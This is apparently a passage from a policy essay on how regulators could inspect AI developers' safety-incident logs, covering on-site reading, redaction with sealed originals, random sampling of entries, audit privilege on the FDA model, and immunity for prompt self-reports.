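A reader can inspect records on the company's premises, as NRC staff do with INPO's evaluations. An agency that takes no copies has none to leak and little to release under a public records law. But an inspector who finds a falsified test date needs to prove it later, so the company would have to preserve the exact version of every file the inspector opened. Reading on the premises also doesn't solve the privilege problem, because showing someone a document can count as disclosing it even if they leave without a copy.

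Companies can redact sensitive details from an entry and still show the deviation. Suppose an entry explains how a tester defeated a biological-weapons filter and adds that a director approved the release on 3 May anyway. The company could replace the method with "a tester defeated the filter by a known type of attack" and keep the date, the approval and the director's rank. It would keep the original under seal, and a reviewer with suitable clearance could compare some of the redacted entries with their originals. METR has already judged whether Anthropic's stated reasons for redacting its own reports were sound, so such checks are feasible.

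A right to sample lets an outsider read part of the log without the company choosing which part. If the outsider draws 20 of 200 entries at random each year, each entry has only a 10% chance of selection, which should reassure the person who wrote it. But if the company wrongly grades four entries as minor every year, the outsider has a 35% chance of drawing at least one of them in a single year and about a 72% chance over three years. The entries need consecutive numbers from the moment staff create them, so that a deletion leaves a visible gap.

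An agency could also copy the FDA's treatment of drug makers. It would read investigations of actual deviations but not internal auditors' reports criticising the safety programme as a whole, and would ask an executive to certify that the company had carried out the audits and acted on them. The agency would need to check how companies classified their records, because a company could otherwise label every embarrassing investigation an "audit". The FDA insists on seeing the records of corrections for this reason.

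Immunity for prompt self-reports would give companies a reason to report their own violations. It could carry conditions like those in the aviation and environmental schemes, such as a short deadline, a duty to fix the problem, and no protection for deliberate violations, repeat offences or serious harm. The EPA also keeps the right to recover any money a company saved by breaking the rules. For an AI developer, that might include the profit from releasing a model three weeks early by skipping a test.

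A regulator's promise of leniency protects a developer less if other authorities can ignore it. The FAA can offer pilots meaningful immunity because it controls their licences. An AI developer that reported a skipped test to California's attorney general in return for leniency could still face action from the Federal Trade Commission, the European Commission, its own shareholders and, from January 2027, New York. Unless a law or an agreement also bound some of them, the developer's lawyers would have good reason to advise against reporting the test.
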